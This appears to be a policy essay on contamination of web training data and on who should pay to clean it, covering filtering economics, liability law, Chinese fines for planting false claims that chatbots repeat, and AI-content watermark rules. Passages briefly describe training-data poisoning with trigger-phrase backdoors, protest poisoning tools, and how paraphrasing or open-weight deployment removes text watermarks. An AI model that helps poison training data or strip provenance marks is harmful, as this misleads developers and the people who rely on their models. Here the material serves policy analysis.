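Today's filters may be crude, but developers have good reason to improve them, since training on bad data makes their products worse. In *Model Collapse and the Right to Uncontaminated Human-Generated Data*, Burden, Chiodo and colleagues call for new regulation but accept that developers have this incentive. They add that a failing model could expose its maker to legal claims. A town's waterworks is in a similar position, because it has to treat river water no matter who polluted it.

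In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed a principle that supports this approach. He argued that accident law should keep down the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. One way to do this is to put the cost on whoever can avoid the harm most cheaply, whether or not they are at fault. Suppose a town could treat its water for $1 million a year, while changing how several hundred farms use fertiliser would cost $5 million. On this principle, the town should treat the water, even though the farms polluted it.

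In some ways, developers are well placed to avoid the harm from polluted data at the lowest cost. Their filters work on old and new pages from every country, including pages whose publishers no court could reach. Developers also know what data they need. A page of formulas may be clutter to one developer and essential to another, and some synthetic text improves training.

Theory also supports filtering. *Why Less is More (Sometimes)* (Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat, 2025) proves that, for a simple model that sorts examples into two categories, selecting the training examples can prevent collapse in cases where training on everything would cause it. But the filter must be good at judging which examples are right, and most web filters do not test for that.

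Developers can also pay for clean data, but that might not keep up the supply. *Market Design for AI* (Farboodi, Golrezaei and Shahshahani, 2026) models a market in which one AI company buys from many creators with strong property rights. The creators' work overlaps. Once the company has bought one recipe site's archive, for example, it has much of what it would learn from a second, so the second site can't charge much. In the model, prices fall too low to reward the effort that good content takes, and the most original creators do worst. The model leaves out competition between AI companies, which might raise prices.

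Developers' third option is to make their own synthetic data. Experiments by Kang and colleagues showed that this data works best when mixed with web text, so it reduces but does not remove the need for good web pages.

Developers also have an incentive to fix only the damage they notice. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (Ostendorff, 2026) describes a quality score as an indirect guide to how well a model will do on standard tests, not a measure of a document's intrinsic quality. *Gaperon* found that one widely used quality classifier put every sample from two well-known tests among the top 5 percent of documents. A developer who selects data by quality score may get good test scores and not notice the loss of rare facts, which would mainly affect people who ask about obscure subjects.

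### Many developers, one crawl

Each developer tends to build its own pipeline for cleaning web data, whereas a town builds one treatment plant for all its residents. *FLUX* (2026), which describes another such pipeline, calls the existing designs for Common Crawl "largely homogeneous". The developers of Olmo 3, CuraWeb and K2-V2 all processed many of the same Common Crawl snapshots.

Sharing data avoids some of this repetition. The Olmo 3 team reused text that another project had already extracted. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), which presents a family of Portuguese models, reused open datasets and processed only newer snapshots, because repeating the work would have been wasteful. Shared data may still need more cleaning. *MoganBert-TR* (2026), which presents a Turkish model, took the Turkish part of a public dataset that others had already filtered and filtered it again with its own Turkish tools.

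An upstream measure, such as having AI companies mark the text their models produce, would be cheaper than all this separate cleaning only if it helped enough developers. In a fictional example, each developer spends $2 million a year removing synthetic pages. The upstream measure costs $15 million a year in total and cuts each developer's bill only to $1.2 million, because developers still have to look for unmarked text.

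| Who trains on the crawl | Separate cleaning only ($ million) | With the upstream measure ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 developers | 30 × 2 = 60 | 15 + 30 × 1.2 = 51 |
| 15 developers | 15 × 2 = 30 | 15 + 15 × 1.2 = 33 |
| 15 developers and 100 small groups | 30 + 100 × 0.1 = 40 | 33 + 100 × 0.05 = 38 |

The measure saves each developer $0.8 million, so it pays for itself once 19 developers benefit. With 15, it costs more than it saves. The last row adds 100 small groups that can't afford to clean their data and lose $100,000 each because their models are worse. The measure halves that loss, so its total savings again exceed its cost. A comparison of cleaning bills alone would leave out these groups because they spend nothing on cleaning.

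The real costs of cleaning data are unknown, but AI companies have one clear advantage over developers who clean it later, because they can record what their models write as they write it. Everyone else has to guess which text came from a model, and guessing is becoming more expensive because cheap detectors miss text from the newest models.

Common Crawl could do some of the filtering for ordinary quality itself, before developers get the data. Ostendorff, who works there, found that about half of the variation in page quality scores is between sites, so a few pages from a site give a fair idea of the rest. In simulations, a crawler that sampled three pages per site and then collected more from the best-scoring sites found up to 7.8 times as many high-scoring pages per page fetched as one that crawled every site to the same shallow depth.

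But everyone who used the crawl would inherit the same mistakes. Ostendorff found that one classifier trained on English gave the typical non-English site a score of 0.29 and the typical English site 0.0005, while another gave English sites higher scores. A crawler that relied on either could collect too few pages in some languages, and no later filter could restore pages it never saved.

### Who has the least means to clean

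Filtering may matter most to developers with the least computing power. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) reports on models with 15 million to 7 billion parameters, trained on samples of Common Crawl. On the smallest sample, models with at least 330 million parameters did better with unfiltered data than with any of five filtered versions, provided they went over the data enough times. Some also improved when the researchers added pages whose words had been shuffled. The smallest model did better with most of the filters, and there was no sign that more training would change this.

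For a crawl of 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues estimate that unfiltered data would become the better choice at about 10^30 computing operations, roughly 2,000 times the largest training run they cite. Filtering is therefore still worthwhile for every developer, but the richest would be the first who could stop. The result applies mainly to junk, since the researchers expect false statements that look like good data to harm large models too. Their data also came from before 2023, when little of the web was written by AI.

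Small languages have a different problem, because cleaning their web text well takes people who can read it. Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues collect web text in seven South Slavic languages, mainly from national domains such as .si for Slovenia. Their 2024 collection holds 17 billion words, of which only 290 million are Montenegrin. For each language, they manually checked the sites that supplied the most text and removed those that were mostly machine-generated, machine-translated or garbled by encoding errors.

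Bad sites among the top 250 accounted for 15 percent of all texts in the 2024 collection for the group's western languages, which include Croatian, Serbian and Slovenian, up from 1 percent in the collection from 2021 and 2022. The researchers think the spread of text generators is the likely cause. But they had inspected only the Slovenian and Croatian parts of the earlier collection, so some of the rise may come from the wider inspection of the later one.

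A research team can manage to check 250 sites, but this misses bad pages on the many smaller sites, where most of the growth in AI text has occurred. The team also has to repeat the work, since 82 percent of the texts in the 2024 collection were not in the earlier one. Automatic detection is a poor substitute, because the detector that Visokay and colleagues tested missed most of the AI text in languages other than English.

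Public research funds paid for much of the South Slavic work, and developers of open Slovenian models have since trained on the resulting data. A company that sells models worldwide would gain little from paying for similar work on Montenegrin. Leaving the cleaning to the people harmed by the pollution works badly when they have neither the money nor the staff to do it.

### Data from before 2022

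Newcomers may be at a disadvantage even if they can pay for cleaning. Burden and colleagues argue that developers who collected data before chatbots were widely used have nearly clean data that nobody can collect again. They compare it to steel made before the first nuclear explosions in 1945. That steel became essential for some nuclear and medical sensors because it contains so little radioactive contamination.

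Burden and colleagues think the companies best placed to obtain clean data are those that ran email, messaging or photo-storage services before 2022, because their archives are private. Established chatbot companies also get fresh human data from millions of users who rate answers, which a newcomer without users lacks. Burden and colleagues suggest requiring the holders of clean data to share it for a fee.

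The comparison with steel is weaker for public web pages. Manufacturing uses up old steel, but anyone can still copy Common Crawl's snapshots from 2013 onwards without using them up. Unlike steel, old text also goes out of date, so incumbents and newcomers alike need recent pages to train a model that knows about recent events. The experiments described earlier also showed that models trained on a mixture of human and synthetic text can match or outperform models trained on web text alone, so clean data may be worth less than Burden and colleagues assume.

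Private archives and user ratings are a more convincing source of lasting advantage, but they would be valuable even if the web were unpolluted. Pollution adds to their value only to the extent that mixed data makes models worse.

If it does, the case for leaving the problem to developers is weaker. Burden and colleagues note that established companies add synthetic text to the web in proportion to their popularity. A company with a large clean archive would suffer less from that text than its rivals and might gain from their difficulties, so it would have little reason to limit what its own model adds.

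Old text is also useful for cleaning, because a tool like SynthSentry needs a sample of human writing for comparison. Public snapshots contain plenty of such writing in English. Myakala and colleagues warn that there may not be enough for medical records or a company's internal documents, and the same could be true of languages with few speakers.

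## Liability for those who cause the damage

When developers clean their own training data, they pay for the pollution themselves. Under a liability rule, they could sue the people who published the polluting pages, which would shift the cost to those publishers. Publishers who expected to pay would then have a reason to take more care. Such a claim would fail at nearly every step for most synthetic content, but it would have a better chance against someone who planted false material on purpose.

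### What a developer would have to prove

Suppose a small company spends $2 million training a model on a recent crawl, and the model turns out to be poor on obscure subjects. The company blames synthetic text and sues the owner of a content farm for negligence. In common-law countries such as the United States and England, it would have to prove four things:

- The owner had a duty to take care not to harm the company.
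- The owner breached that duty by being less careful than a reasonable person.
- The breach caused the damage.
- The law allows compensation for that kind of damage.

Drivers owe a duty to other road users because they can foresee that careless driving will hurt someone. A publisher can foresee that crawlers will copy a page, but has no dealings with the developers who train on it and doesn't know how many there are. Judges are wary of imposing a duty in cases like this, because one careless act could make a person liable to an unlimited number of strangers.

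To find a breach, a court would need a standard of careful publishing. Writing a page with a chatbot is generally lawful, the page may be accurate, and some synthetic text improves training. It is hard to say what a reasonable plumber should have done differently when using a chatbot to write a guide to frozen pipes. A law requiring publishers to label synthetic text would make a breach easier to prove, because courts can treat breaking a safety rule as evidence of carelessness.

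To decide causation, courts usually ask whether the damage would have happened without the defendant's act. For a single page, it would have, because removing one page from a crawl of 2.1 billion would leave the model practically unchanged. Even a large content farm contributes little. The network of 18 sites that He and Govindan traced to one advertising account carries about 290,000 posts, or one page in 7,200 if the crawl captured them all. Under the formula of Dohmatob and colleagues, with 23.6 percent of the crawl synthetic, replacing all those posts with human pages would cut the permanent error by about 0.12 percent. If synthetic text had wasted the company's entire $2 million, the network's share would be about $2,300, far less than the cost of a lawsuit.

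In pollution cases, courts sometimes relax the usual test for causation. When several factories pollute the same river, each may be liable for its own contribution, even if its waste alone would have done no harm. But a court still needs evidence that the contribution was more than trivial. The content farm's owner could also argue that the developer chose the data and the filters.

The last step may be the hardest, because negligence law generally compensates people for injury, property damage and the financial losses that follow from either, but not for financial loss alone. In *Spartan Steel v Martin*, an English case from 1972, contractors carelessly cut a cable and left a steelworks without power. The steelworks recovered the value lost on the metal in its furnace and the profit it would have made on that metal, but nothing for four more batches it could have melted while the power was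 off.

A developer's losses are mostly like those four batches, since they consist of wasted computing time, extra filtering and lost sales. The synthetic page leaves the developer's computers and files intact. The crawl is still an accurate copy of the web, and the page did not make the model worse than it was before.

This rule has exceptions. In *Union Oil v. Oppen* (1974), a US appeals court let commercial fishermen claim lost profits after an oil spill off Santa Barbara, although they didn't own the fish. The case is a helpful precedent for developers, who also make their living from a resource that nobody owns. But the fishermen were an obvious group of victims, and the oil came from one offshore platform.

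Public nuisance avoids some of these problems. It is an unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares, such as the right to use a river or a road. A public authority can ask a court to order the polluter to stop, even if the authority has suffered no loss. A private claimant must show that it suffered a different kind of harm from the rest of the public. A developer could probably show this, because it trains models on web data and most people only read the web.

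It would be harder to show that the public has a right to web text that is fit for training. Publishers also have a right to free expression, and a court that ordered them to stop would have to say which pages were unlawful. A suit against the AI companies would face another difficulty, because some courts refuse to apply public nuisance law to lawful products. In 2021, for example, Oklahoma's Supreme Court overturned a $465 million award against Johnson & Johnson over opioid painkillers.

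### When the threat of a lawsuit works

Even if developers could win such cases, the threat of a lawsuit might not change how publishers behave. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1983) identified four factors that determine whether liability or regulation controls a risk better: who knows more about the risk, whether the person who causes harm can pay for it, whether that person might escape a lawsuit, and how much each system costs to run.

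The companion paper, Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), shows how two of these factors weaken liability. Let x be the amount a person spends on care, p(x) the probability of an accident at that level of care, and h the harm an accident would do. The best level of care for society is the one that minimises

x + p(x) × h

Someone who is worried only about a lawsuit instead minimises

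x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

Here q is the probability that a victim sues and y is the person's total assets, which limit what a court can collect. Suppose a publisher with $10,000 in assets could do $50,000 of harm and has a 1 percent chance of being sued. That publisher will take only as much care as if the harm were $100 (1 percent of $10,000).

For ordinary synthetic pages, the probability of a suit, q, is close to zero. Shavell mentions health and environmental risks as cases where victims may never sue, because the harm is hard to trace or is spread over many people. Harm from synthetic web text is both. Many small publishers also have few assets, but this matters less because each one does so little harm.

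Liability works well when the people who create a risk understand it better than a regulator does, because they can then judge how much care to take. Publishers know how they made a page but have little idea how it will affect a model. Developers know more about those effects, and a regulator could learn from their experiments.

Lawsuits can be cheap to administer when accidents are rare, because courts are needed only after something goes wrong. With web data pollution, however, millions of domains may each do a tiny amount of harm, and every claim would require expert testimony about training data.

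All four factors therefore count against relying on liability for ordinary publishers. But regulation has a weakness too, because a regulator who can't assess each publisher has to set one standard for all. In Shavell's model, the best single standard suits a person who poses an average risk, so it is too strict for safer people and too lenient for more dangerous ones. A rule strict enough for a network of content farms would needlessly burden a dog-walking service.

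The model often favours combining a moderate regulatory standard for everyone with the threat of liability, which pushes those who pose the greatest risk to take more care. Liability adds nothing if polluters are too unlikely to be sued or have too little money to pay damages. It might still help with large content networks and AI companies, which are easy to find and can afford to pay.

### Dividing the bill by market share

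A developer who sued the AI companies could rarely prove whose model had written a particular page. US courts have sometimes excused claimants from identifying the culprit, most famously in the Supreme Court of California's *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980).

Judith Sindell's mother took DES, a synthetic hormone, while pregnant with her to prevent a miscarriage. Sindell alleged that the drug later gave her a tumour. About 200 companies had made DES, and after so many years she could not tell which of them had made her mother's pills.

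The court started from an earlier case, *Summers v. Tice* (1948), in which two hunters had carelessly fired towards the same man. Nobody could tell whose shot had hit the man's eye, so the court in that case held both hunters liable unless one could prove that his shot had not caused the injury. Applying that rule to Sindell's case would have been unfair, because only five of the 200 companies were before the court and the company responsible might not be among them.

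The judges instead based liability on sales. If the companies in court had together sold a substantial share of the DES that Sindell's mother might have taken, each would pay a share of the damages equal to its market share. A company could avoid liability by proving that it couldn't have made the pills she took. One had already done so by showing that it made no DES until after Sindell's birth.

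The court decided the case four to three. Justice Richardson dissented, objecting that a company might have to pay even though it had probably played no part in the injury.

In some ways, AI companies fit this rule well. A few of them run the most popular chatbots, and they can measure how much text their models produce. Richardson's objection is also weaker here, because a large crawl probably contains text from every major company's models, so all of them contributed something.

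The comparison fails mainly because chatbot text varies in quality. The DES companies all used the same formula, so a company with 20 percent of the sales had probably caused about 20 percent of the harm. Suppose one AI company's models wrote 80 percent of the synthetic text on the web and another's wrote 20 percent, but each of the second company's pages did four times as much damage. Each company would have caused half the harm, yet the first would pay 80 percent of the damages.

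Some AI-generated text does no harm. Kang and colleagues found in experiments that moderate amounts of rephrased web text improved training, so a company whose customers mostly use its model to polish their own drafts might have made the web more useful. The effect depends as much on the customers as on the model, since the same chatbot can help one person translate a research summary and another fill a website with low-quality articles.

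A court would also have trouble defining the market. In Sindell's case, the judges counted only DES sold to prevent miscarriages. The equivalent would be AI-generated text that people publish. AI companies cannot count how much of their models' output is published, and their figures would leave out text from models that people run themselves.

The ruling also solved only the problem of identifying the manufacturer. Sindell still had to prove that DES had caused her illness and that the companies were at fault. A developer would likewise have to prove that synthetic text had damaged its model, and would still face the rule against recovering purely financial loss. Many of the developers with the largest losses would also be defendants, and one with 40 percent of the market would have to bear 40 percent of its own claim.

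### Mistakes that spread through professional work

Some people who publish AI-written text, such as lawyers and doctors, can already lose their licences or have to pay damages for careless work. *The Invisible Ripple Effect* (Haber, 2026) argues that professional liability misses much of the harm because errors spread when people reuse each other's work.

For example, a lawyer might file a brief that cites a case a chatbot invented. Other lawyers copy the citation from a shared collection of briefs, and a judge repeats it in an opinion. Each repetition makes the citation look more trustworthy. By the time anyone sues the first lawyer, the false citation is in many other documents, whose authors had some reason to believe it.

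Courts can punish the first lawyer, but do so unevenly. A US federal rule requires lawyers to certify that the claims in their filings have proper support. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a court sanctioned lawyers who had lied about using a chatbot. According to Haber, lawyers who carelessly trust a chatbot often avoid serious consequences, partly because the rule gives them a chance to withdraw a filing and partly because some sanctions require bad faith. Many other people who write influential documents have no professional licence that could be revoked. In May 2025, a White House health commission published a report citing nonexistent sources.

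A public database that Haber cites listed 979 court cases involving AI fabrications by March 2026. Someone caught these mistakes, so they are evidence that fabrication is common in court filings, but not of how often it spreads unnoticed. The argument about reuse is still convincing for the web, where nobody checks most pages. Haber proposes intervening at several points, from preventing flawed output to correcting decisions that relied on it.

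The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies from 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for defective products even if they weren't careless, and it counts software, including AI systems, as a product. A patient injured by a defective medical AI system might therefore have a claim against its maker.

The directive would not help a developer whose training data was contaminated. Only individuals can claim compensation, and only for death, injury, damage to property, or the destruction or corruption of data that is not used for professional purposes. The directive also does not treat information as a product, so it does not cover the text of a web page. Haber adds that it does not cover immaterial harms such as misinformation. The European Commission proposed a separate law on AI liability but has withdrawn it. Haber notes that this law, too, would have required claimants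 to prove causation.

The directive could still affect the data commons indirectly. A company that has to pay when its model injures someone has more reason to check its training data for planted falsehoods. The developer then bears the cost of checking, much as a town's treatment plant bears the cost of meeting a drinking-water standard.

### Poisoners and protesters

A person who plants a backdoor means to change someone else's model, so a court would have fewer doubts about duty and breach. Claimants can also recover purely financial losses for some deliberate wrongs, such as fraud. Causation may be easier to prove as well. If a model writes gibberish after an odd phrase that occurs in only 250 of its training documents, a text search will find those documents. Identifying the person who wrote them is harder, especially if that person posted them as comments on other people's sites.

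Computer-misuse law may also apply. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to intentionally damage a protected computer without authorisation by knowingly transmitting information. Damage includes impairing the integrity of data or of a system. A prosecutor could argue that a model is a system and that poisoning it impairs its integrity. The defendant could reply that the developer's own crawler requested the page and its own software changed the model.

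A British case gives some support to the prosecution. In *DPP v Lennon* (2006), Lennon, a teenager, had sent about five million emails to a former employer. The High Court held that the employer's implied consent to receive email did not cover messages sent to disrupt its system. Similarly, a crawler's operator might consent to receive ordinary pages, including their mistakes, but not pages designed for sabotage. The comparison is imperfect because Lennon sent the emails unprompted, whereas a website only responds to a crawler's request.

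That difference matters even more for the protest tools described earlier. Their users can argue that they pay for their own servers and don't owe accurate text to uninvited visitors. The argument is stronger if the crawler ignored the site's robots.txt file, the customary way to ask crawlers to stay away from certain pages.

It is also stronger for some tools than for others. Nepenthes mainly wastes a crawler's time, and artists who use Glaze are altering their own pictures. Poison Fountain's deliberate errors could eventually harm people who never crawled anything, such as the users of faulty software. Even the AI developer may not have ignored any notice, because many teams get their pages from a public crawl or a shared dataset.

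The law on trespass limits what owners may do to intruders. In *Katko v. Briney* (1971), Iowa's Supreme Court upheld damages for a trespasser injured by a shotgun trap in an empty farmhouse. The case concerned serious bodily injury, so it is only a weak analogy for bad text. A developer would also have to prove a loss, which would be difficult if a few hundred protest pages were scattered among billions.

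### China's fines for planting false claims

In 2026, Chinese regulators fined at least two companies that had published false claims for chatbots to repeat. Both sold generative engine optimisation (GEO), the practice of publishing material that chatbots are likely to use in their answers. GEO can be done honestly, but some companies invent reviews and experts. *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (北京青年报, 2026), a Beijing newspaper report, describes an exposé that March in which chatbots recommended a smart wristband that did not exist. The trade continued afterwards, and the publicity made more people aware of it.

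One of the companies was Baifu Technology in Beijing. The Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻 reported in *6块荣誉牌匾是假的，“市场占有率49%”也是假的，百付科技被罚5万元并道歉* (2026) that Baifu claimed a score of 99.6, a 49 percent market share and a 99 percent renewal rate. It had adapted these figures from other companies' publicity and paid intermediaries to publish them on several platforms, which helped its ranking in AI search. It also used chatbots to write articles for its clients and posted them online without checking whether they were true. Some contracts promised a top-three or top-five result. The local regulator fined Baifu 50,000 yuan, or about $7,000.

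In October, the regulator in Shenzhen fined a second company the same amount. IT之家's *给AI植入广告涉“虚假宣传”，深圳一家GEO服务商被市场监管局处以5万元罚款* (2026), a report by a technology news site, says the company tested chatbots to learn what they tended to cite, then invented industry ratings and posted them on several social platforms. The regulator treated this as false advertising.

False advertising is much easier to prove than negligence. 陈 and 朱 (2026), two competition-law scholars at Nankai University, explain in their commentary *厘清GEO“优化”与“投毒”边界* that a regulator doesn't necessarily have to show that a chatbot repeated the claim or that a customer believed it. The advertising only has to meet the legal definition of false. This avoids having to trace damage through a model. The US Federal Trade Commission also prohibits fake reviews, including AI-written ones.

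A charge of disrupting the chatbot itself would be harder to prove. IT之家 reports that the Beijing regulator considered Baifu's conduct an interference with AI search products. But 陈 and 朱 caution that a chatbot can cite something false without being disrupted in the legal sense. Because a chatbot's answers vary and a single one proves little, they recommend repeated tests over time and records of what the company published.

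One proposal would hold a client mainly responsible if it ordered or knowingly allowed false claims, and a generative engine optimization (GEO) company responsible if it invented them or knowingly helped. The AI company would be neither automatically liable nor exempt. Material that is true but one-sided is a harder case, especially if a company publishes it many times.

It is too early to say whether the fines deter anyone. They are small, and two cases are too few to judge a whole trade by. Both companies were also identifiable to a regulator, unlike an anonymous propagandist. Their false claims probably reached chatbots mainly through search, so the fines do more to protect current answers than future training data. However, crawlers can collect the same pages, so a fine that leads a company to delete them quickly may keep them out of later snapshots.

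Deleting the original article often isn't enough, because other sites may have copied it. 陈 and 朱 therefore want clients and GEO companies to record what they wrote and where and when they published it. They also suggest that platforms and AI companies record where content came from. Without these records, an investigator who finds a false claim in a chatbot's answer may be unable to learn who paid for it.

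## Labels and watermarks that record where content came from

Investigators tracing a false claim need to know who published it, and developers choosing training data want to know which pages are AI-generated. The European Union, China and California now require AI companies to mark at least some of what their models produce. These laws rely on disclosure, which environmental regulators have used since the 1980s.

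### What happened when factories had to report

A disclosure rule lets a factory keep polluting but requires it to tell the public how much it releases, so that neighbours, journalists and investors can put pressure on it. The best-known example is the US Toxics Release Inventory, which Congress created in 1986 as a small part of a law on chemical emergencies. Certain manufacturers had to report their releases of toxic chemicals every year, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had to publish the figures. Beierle's *Environmental Information Disclosure* reports that the first figures, published in 1989, showed about 6 billion pounds of chemicals from 22,000 facilities. By 1999, reported releases of the chemicals that had been on the list throughout had fallen by nearly half.

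It is less clear how much disclosure contributed to this fall. The Transparency Policy Project notes that companies could estimate their releases and change the method without notice, so some of the reported fall may not have been real. Congress also tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990, which gave factories another reason to cut emissions. Bui points out in *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions* that earlier evidence came mainly from the stock market, where heavy polluters lost value. A lower share price gives managers a motive to pollute less but does not prove that they did.

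Companies also differed in how much pressure they felt. *The informational value of Toxics Release Inventory performance* (2013) found that investors' reactions to the figures varied by industry. Doshi, Dowell and Toffel studied thousands of plants after the EPA lengthened the list of chemicals, and found that those close to their company's headquarters improved faster.

The inventory covered known plants that could at least estimate what they released. The June 2026 crawl covered about 1,500 domains for every facility in the first inventory, and most domain owners don't count machine-written sentences. The new AI laws therefore attach the disclosure to each piece of content and put much of the work on the companies whose models produce it.

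### Signed metadata, watermarks and visible labels

Metadata is information stored with a file, such as the date of a photograph. Anyone can edit ordinary metadata, but the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, publishes a standard for metadata that reveals tampering.

When a company's model makes a picture, the company's software can write a record of how the picture was made and add a hash, a short code calculated from the picture's data. The software then signs the record with a secret cryptographic key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key and recalculate the hash. If someone has altered the picture or the record, the check fails.

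Signed metadata is hard to forge, but screenshots don't preserve it, and many websites discard it when they compress uploads. In October 2025 *The Washington Post* uploaded an AI-made video with C2PA metadata to eight social platforms, and only YouTube told viewers that the video was not real. The Next Web's *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude's output worldwide* reports that C2PA had more than 6,000 members and affiliates by early 2026, but that adoption was uneven.

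A watermark is part of the content itself. In a picture, it can be a pattern of tiny changes to the pixels. Google designed its SynthID image watermark to survive screenshots, resizing and compression. In text, a watermark usually has to be in the choice of words.

A visible label is a notice for readers, such as an "AI" icon on a picture or a line under a headline. People can read it without special software, but anyone can crop it out or delete it.

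### How a text watermark works

A language model writes by choosing one token at a time, and each candidate token has its own probability. In 2023, researchers at the University of Maryland published a simple way to watermark the resulting text. Before each choice, a program uses a secret key and the previous token to divide the vocabulary at random into a "green" list and a "red" list. It slightly raises the probability of the green tokens. The lists change at every step, so a reader sees no pattern.

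Someone with the key can recreate the lists and count the green tokens. Call the green share of the vocabulary g and the number of tokens T. A human writer doesn't know the lists, so about g × T of the tokens should be green by chance. The detector measures how far the actual count, G, is above that:

z = (G − gT) / √(T × g × (1 − g))

The bottom of the fraction is the standard deviation, the typical size of a chance variation. With 200 tokens and a green share of 0.25, chance would produce about 50 green tokens, with a standard deviation of 6.1. If the detector finds 90, then

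z = (90 − 50) / 6.1 ≈ 6.5

If each token is drawn independently, an unmarked text has less than a one-in-a-billion chance of scoring this high. Repeated phrases break that assumption, so a well-designed detector counts each repeated pair of tokens only once.

Short texts give much weaker evidence. If 9 of 20 tokens are green, the green share is the same 45 percent, but z is only about 2.1. About one unmarked text in 25 would have at least that many green tokens by chance.

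Rewriting also weakens the mark. Each green list depends on the previous token, so changing one word can affect two of the detector's tests. If someone rewrites the 200-token passage so that half of the tests behave as they would for human text, the expected green count falls from 90 to 70, and z falls to 3.3. About one unmarked text in 1,000 would score that high.

Whether a watermark detector's false positive rate is acceptable depends on how the detector is used. A university that accused every student whose work was flagged would sometimes accuse an innocent one. If a developer deleted every flagged page from its training data, it would lose only about 0.1 percent of the unmarked pages, which is worthwhile if many of the other deleted pages are harmful.

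The method also works only when the model has several suitable words to choose from. If a user asks for the exact text of a famous speech, the program cannot favour green words without introducing mistakes.

SynthID's text version chooses words by a different method, but its detector also looks for a statistical pattern that depends on a secret key. Anthropic's Claude models will use a version of this watermark, according to Information Age. InfoQ (2026), a software news site, reports that the text watermark does not record who the customer is or what they asked. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that experts reject some users' complaints that watermarks make AI writing worse.

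### What removes the marks

| | Signed metadata | Text watermark | Visible label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing | Usually lost, because the new text is a new file | Weaker with each change | Lost unless the writer keeps it |
| Short text | Still works in a file that can hold it | Too little evidence | Still works |
| Stripping metadata | Lost | Unaffected | Unaffected |
| Open-weight models | User can leave out the signature | User can switch it off | User decides whether to add it |

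All three methods are hard to apply to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In the green-list method, the watermark comes from the program that chooses the words, not from the model's weights, so a user who runs the model privately can use a program that doesn't add the watermark. Developers can instead train a model to favour certain words, but further training can weaken that tendency.

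Anthropic warns that the detector for its text watermarks may miss Claude's text if the text is short, heavily rewritten or mixed with other writing, according to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026). Anthropic also warns that the detector may find a mark in a person's own text that Claude only proofread, formatted or translated.

A watermark records that a model generated the words, but not how much of the content came from a person. This matters for training because a research summary translated by a model and an article generated from a keyword could carry the same watermark but affect a later model differently.

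### Article 50 of the EU's AI Act

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. Companies that provide AI systems must put a machine-readable mark on synthetic text, images, audio and video, and must offer a way to detect the mark. For systems on the market before that date, companies had until 2 December 2026 to comply. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies, the limit is the lower of the two.

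The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) exclude grammar corrections, translations, source code and very short outputs such as captions from the marking requirement. Summaries need a mark, as do rewrites that change the meaning or style. Content generated before 2 August 2026 does not need to be marked retroactively. Jonniaux (2026), in *AI Act*, suggested a broader rule by telling French readers on the eve of the December deadline that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude would have to sign everything they produced.

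The Act separately requires deployers, the people and organisations that use AI professionally, to visibly label deepfakes, as well as AI-written text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, such as politics, health or consumer safety. This duty does not cover novels or most product descriptions. Much of the AI text on the web comes from ordinary businesses, so many of their pages will not need a visible label, although the AI company must still put a hidden mark in the text.

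A deployer can also leave out the text label if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Under the guidelines, the reviewer must know the subject and check the facts. Correcting the spelling is not enough, and the exception no longer applies if AI substantially edits the text after the review.

This exception makes the visible label a poor measure of how much of the web is synthetic, since a newspaper could publish hundreds of reviewed AI articles without labeling them. But it also gives publishers a reason to check facts, which may improve the data commons more than a label would. A content farm that paid a competent person to check every article would publish fewer errors and probably fewer articles.

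A voluntary code of practice, published on 10 June 2026, sets out how companies can comply. Reed Smith, a law firm, reports that the Commission and the EU's AI Board judged it adequate in July. Companies that don't sign have to show that their own methods work as well. Another law firm, Wilson Sonsini (2026), summarises the main technical commitments:

- Most content needs both signed metadata and an invisible watermark.
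- Text under 200 tokens needs no watermark.
- Detection tools must generally be free and must not keep the content that people submit.

Ordinary text copied from a chat window cannot carry metadata, so a watermark alone is enough for such text, according to a summary by Paul, Weiss. The code does not name C2PA, but the IPTC, which sets metadata standards for the news industry, concludes in CEPIC's *European AI Office releases Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) that no other technology meets the code's requirements for signed metadata. Companies that sign the code must also keep recognisable metadata marks on material their systems transform and forbid users from removing them.

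The Act's main gap is that Article 50 does not require platforms that only host or pass on other people's content to preserve the marks after publication. The Commission merely encourages them to do so. Article 50 covers providers of open-source AI systems, but not those who release only a model as a component for others to build on.

### China and California

China's labelling measures took effect on 1 September 2025, almost a year before Article 50. AI services must add visible labels to several kinds of content, including chatbot text, and hidden labels to the metadata of files. The measures encourage watermarks but do not require them. Users can ask for a copy without a visible label if they accept responsibility for labelling it, and the company must then keep a record for at least six months.

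Chinese platforms must also check for the labels. If a file's metadata identifies it as AI-generated, the platform must tell readers so. If the metadata is missing but the user declares AI use, or the platform finds other signs of it, the platform must show readers a more cautious notice. The label may therefore reach the published page even if the person who posted the file did nothing.

California's AI Transparency Act took effect on 2 August 2026, after lawmakers delayed it from 1 January. It applies to AI systems with more than a million monthly users. As ComplexDiscovery's *Law professors propose a three-part test for what counts as AI slop* explains, the companies that provide them must put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio and offer a free tool that detects it. The disclosure records the company, the system, the time and a unique identifier. Large platforms take on duties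 on 1 January 2027, and camera makers a year later. The law does not cover text, so it does little for the training of language models.

| | EU | China | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 2 August 2026 | 1 September 2025 | 2 August 2026 |
| Hidden mark in text | Required, with exceptions | Metadata in text files | Not required |
| Visible label on text | Some public-interest text | Required for chatbots and similar services | Not required |
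| Duty on platforms | Encouraged to keep marks | Must check for labels | From January 2027, excluding text |

### How many companies comply

Most of the evidence on compliance is about images. Rijsbosch and colleagues examined 50 widely used image generators before Article 50 applied and found that only a minority marked their output adequately (2025, cited in Dolezal and colleagues).

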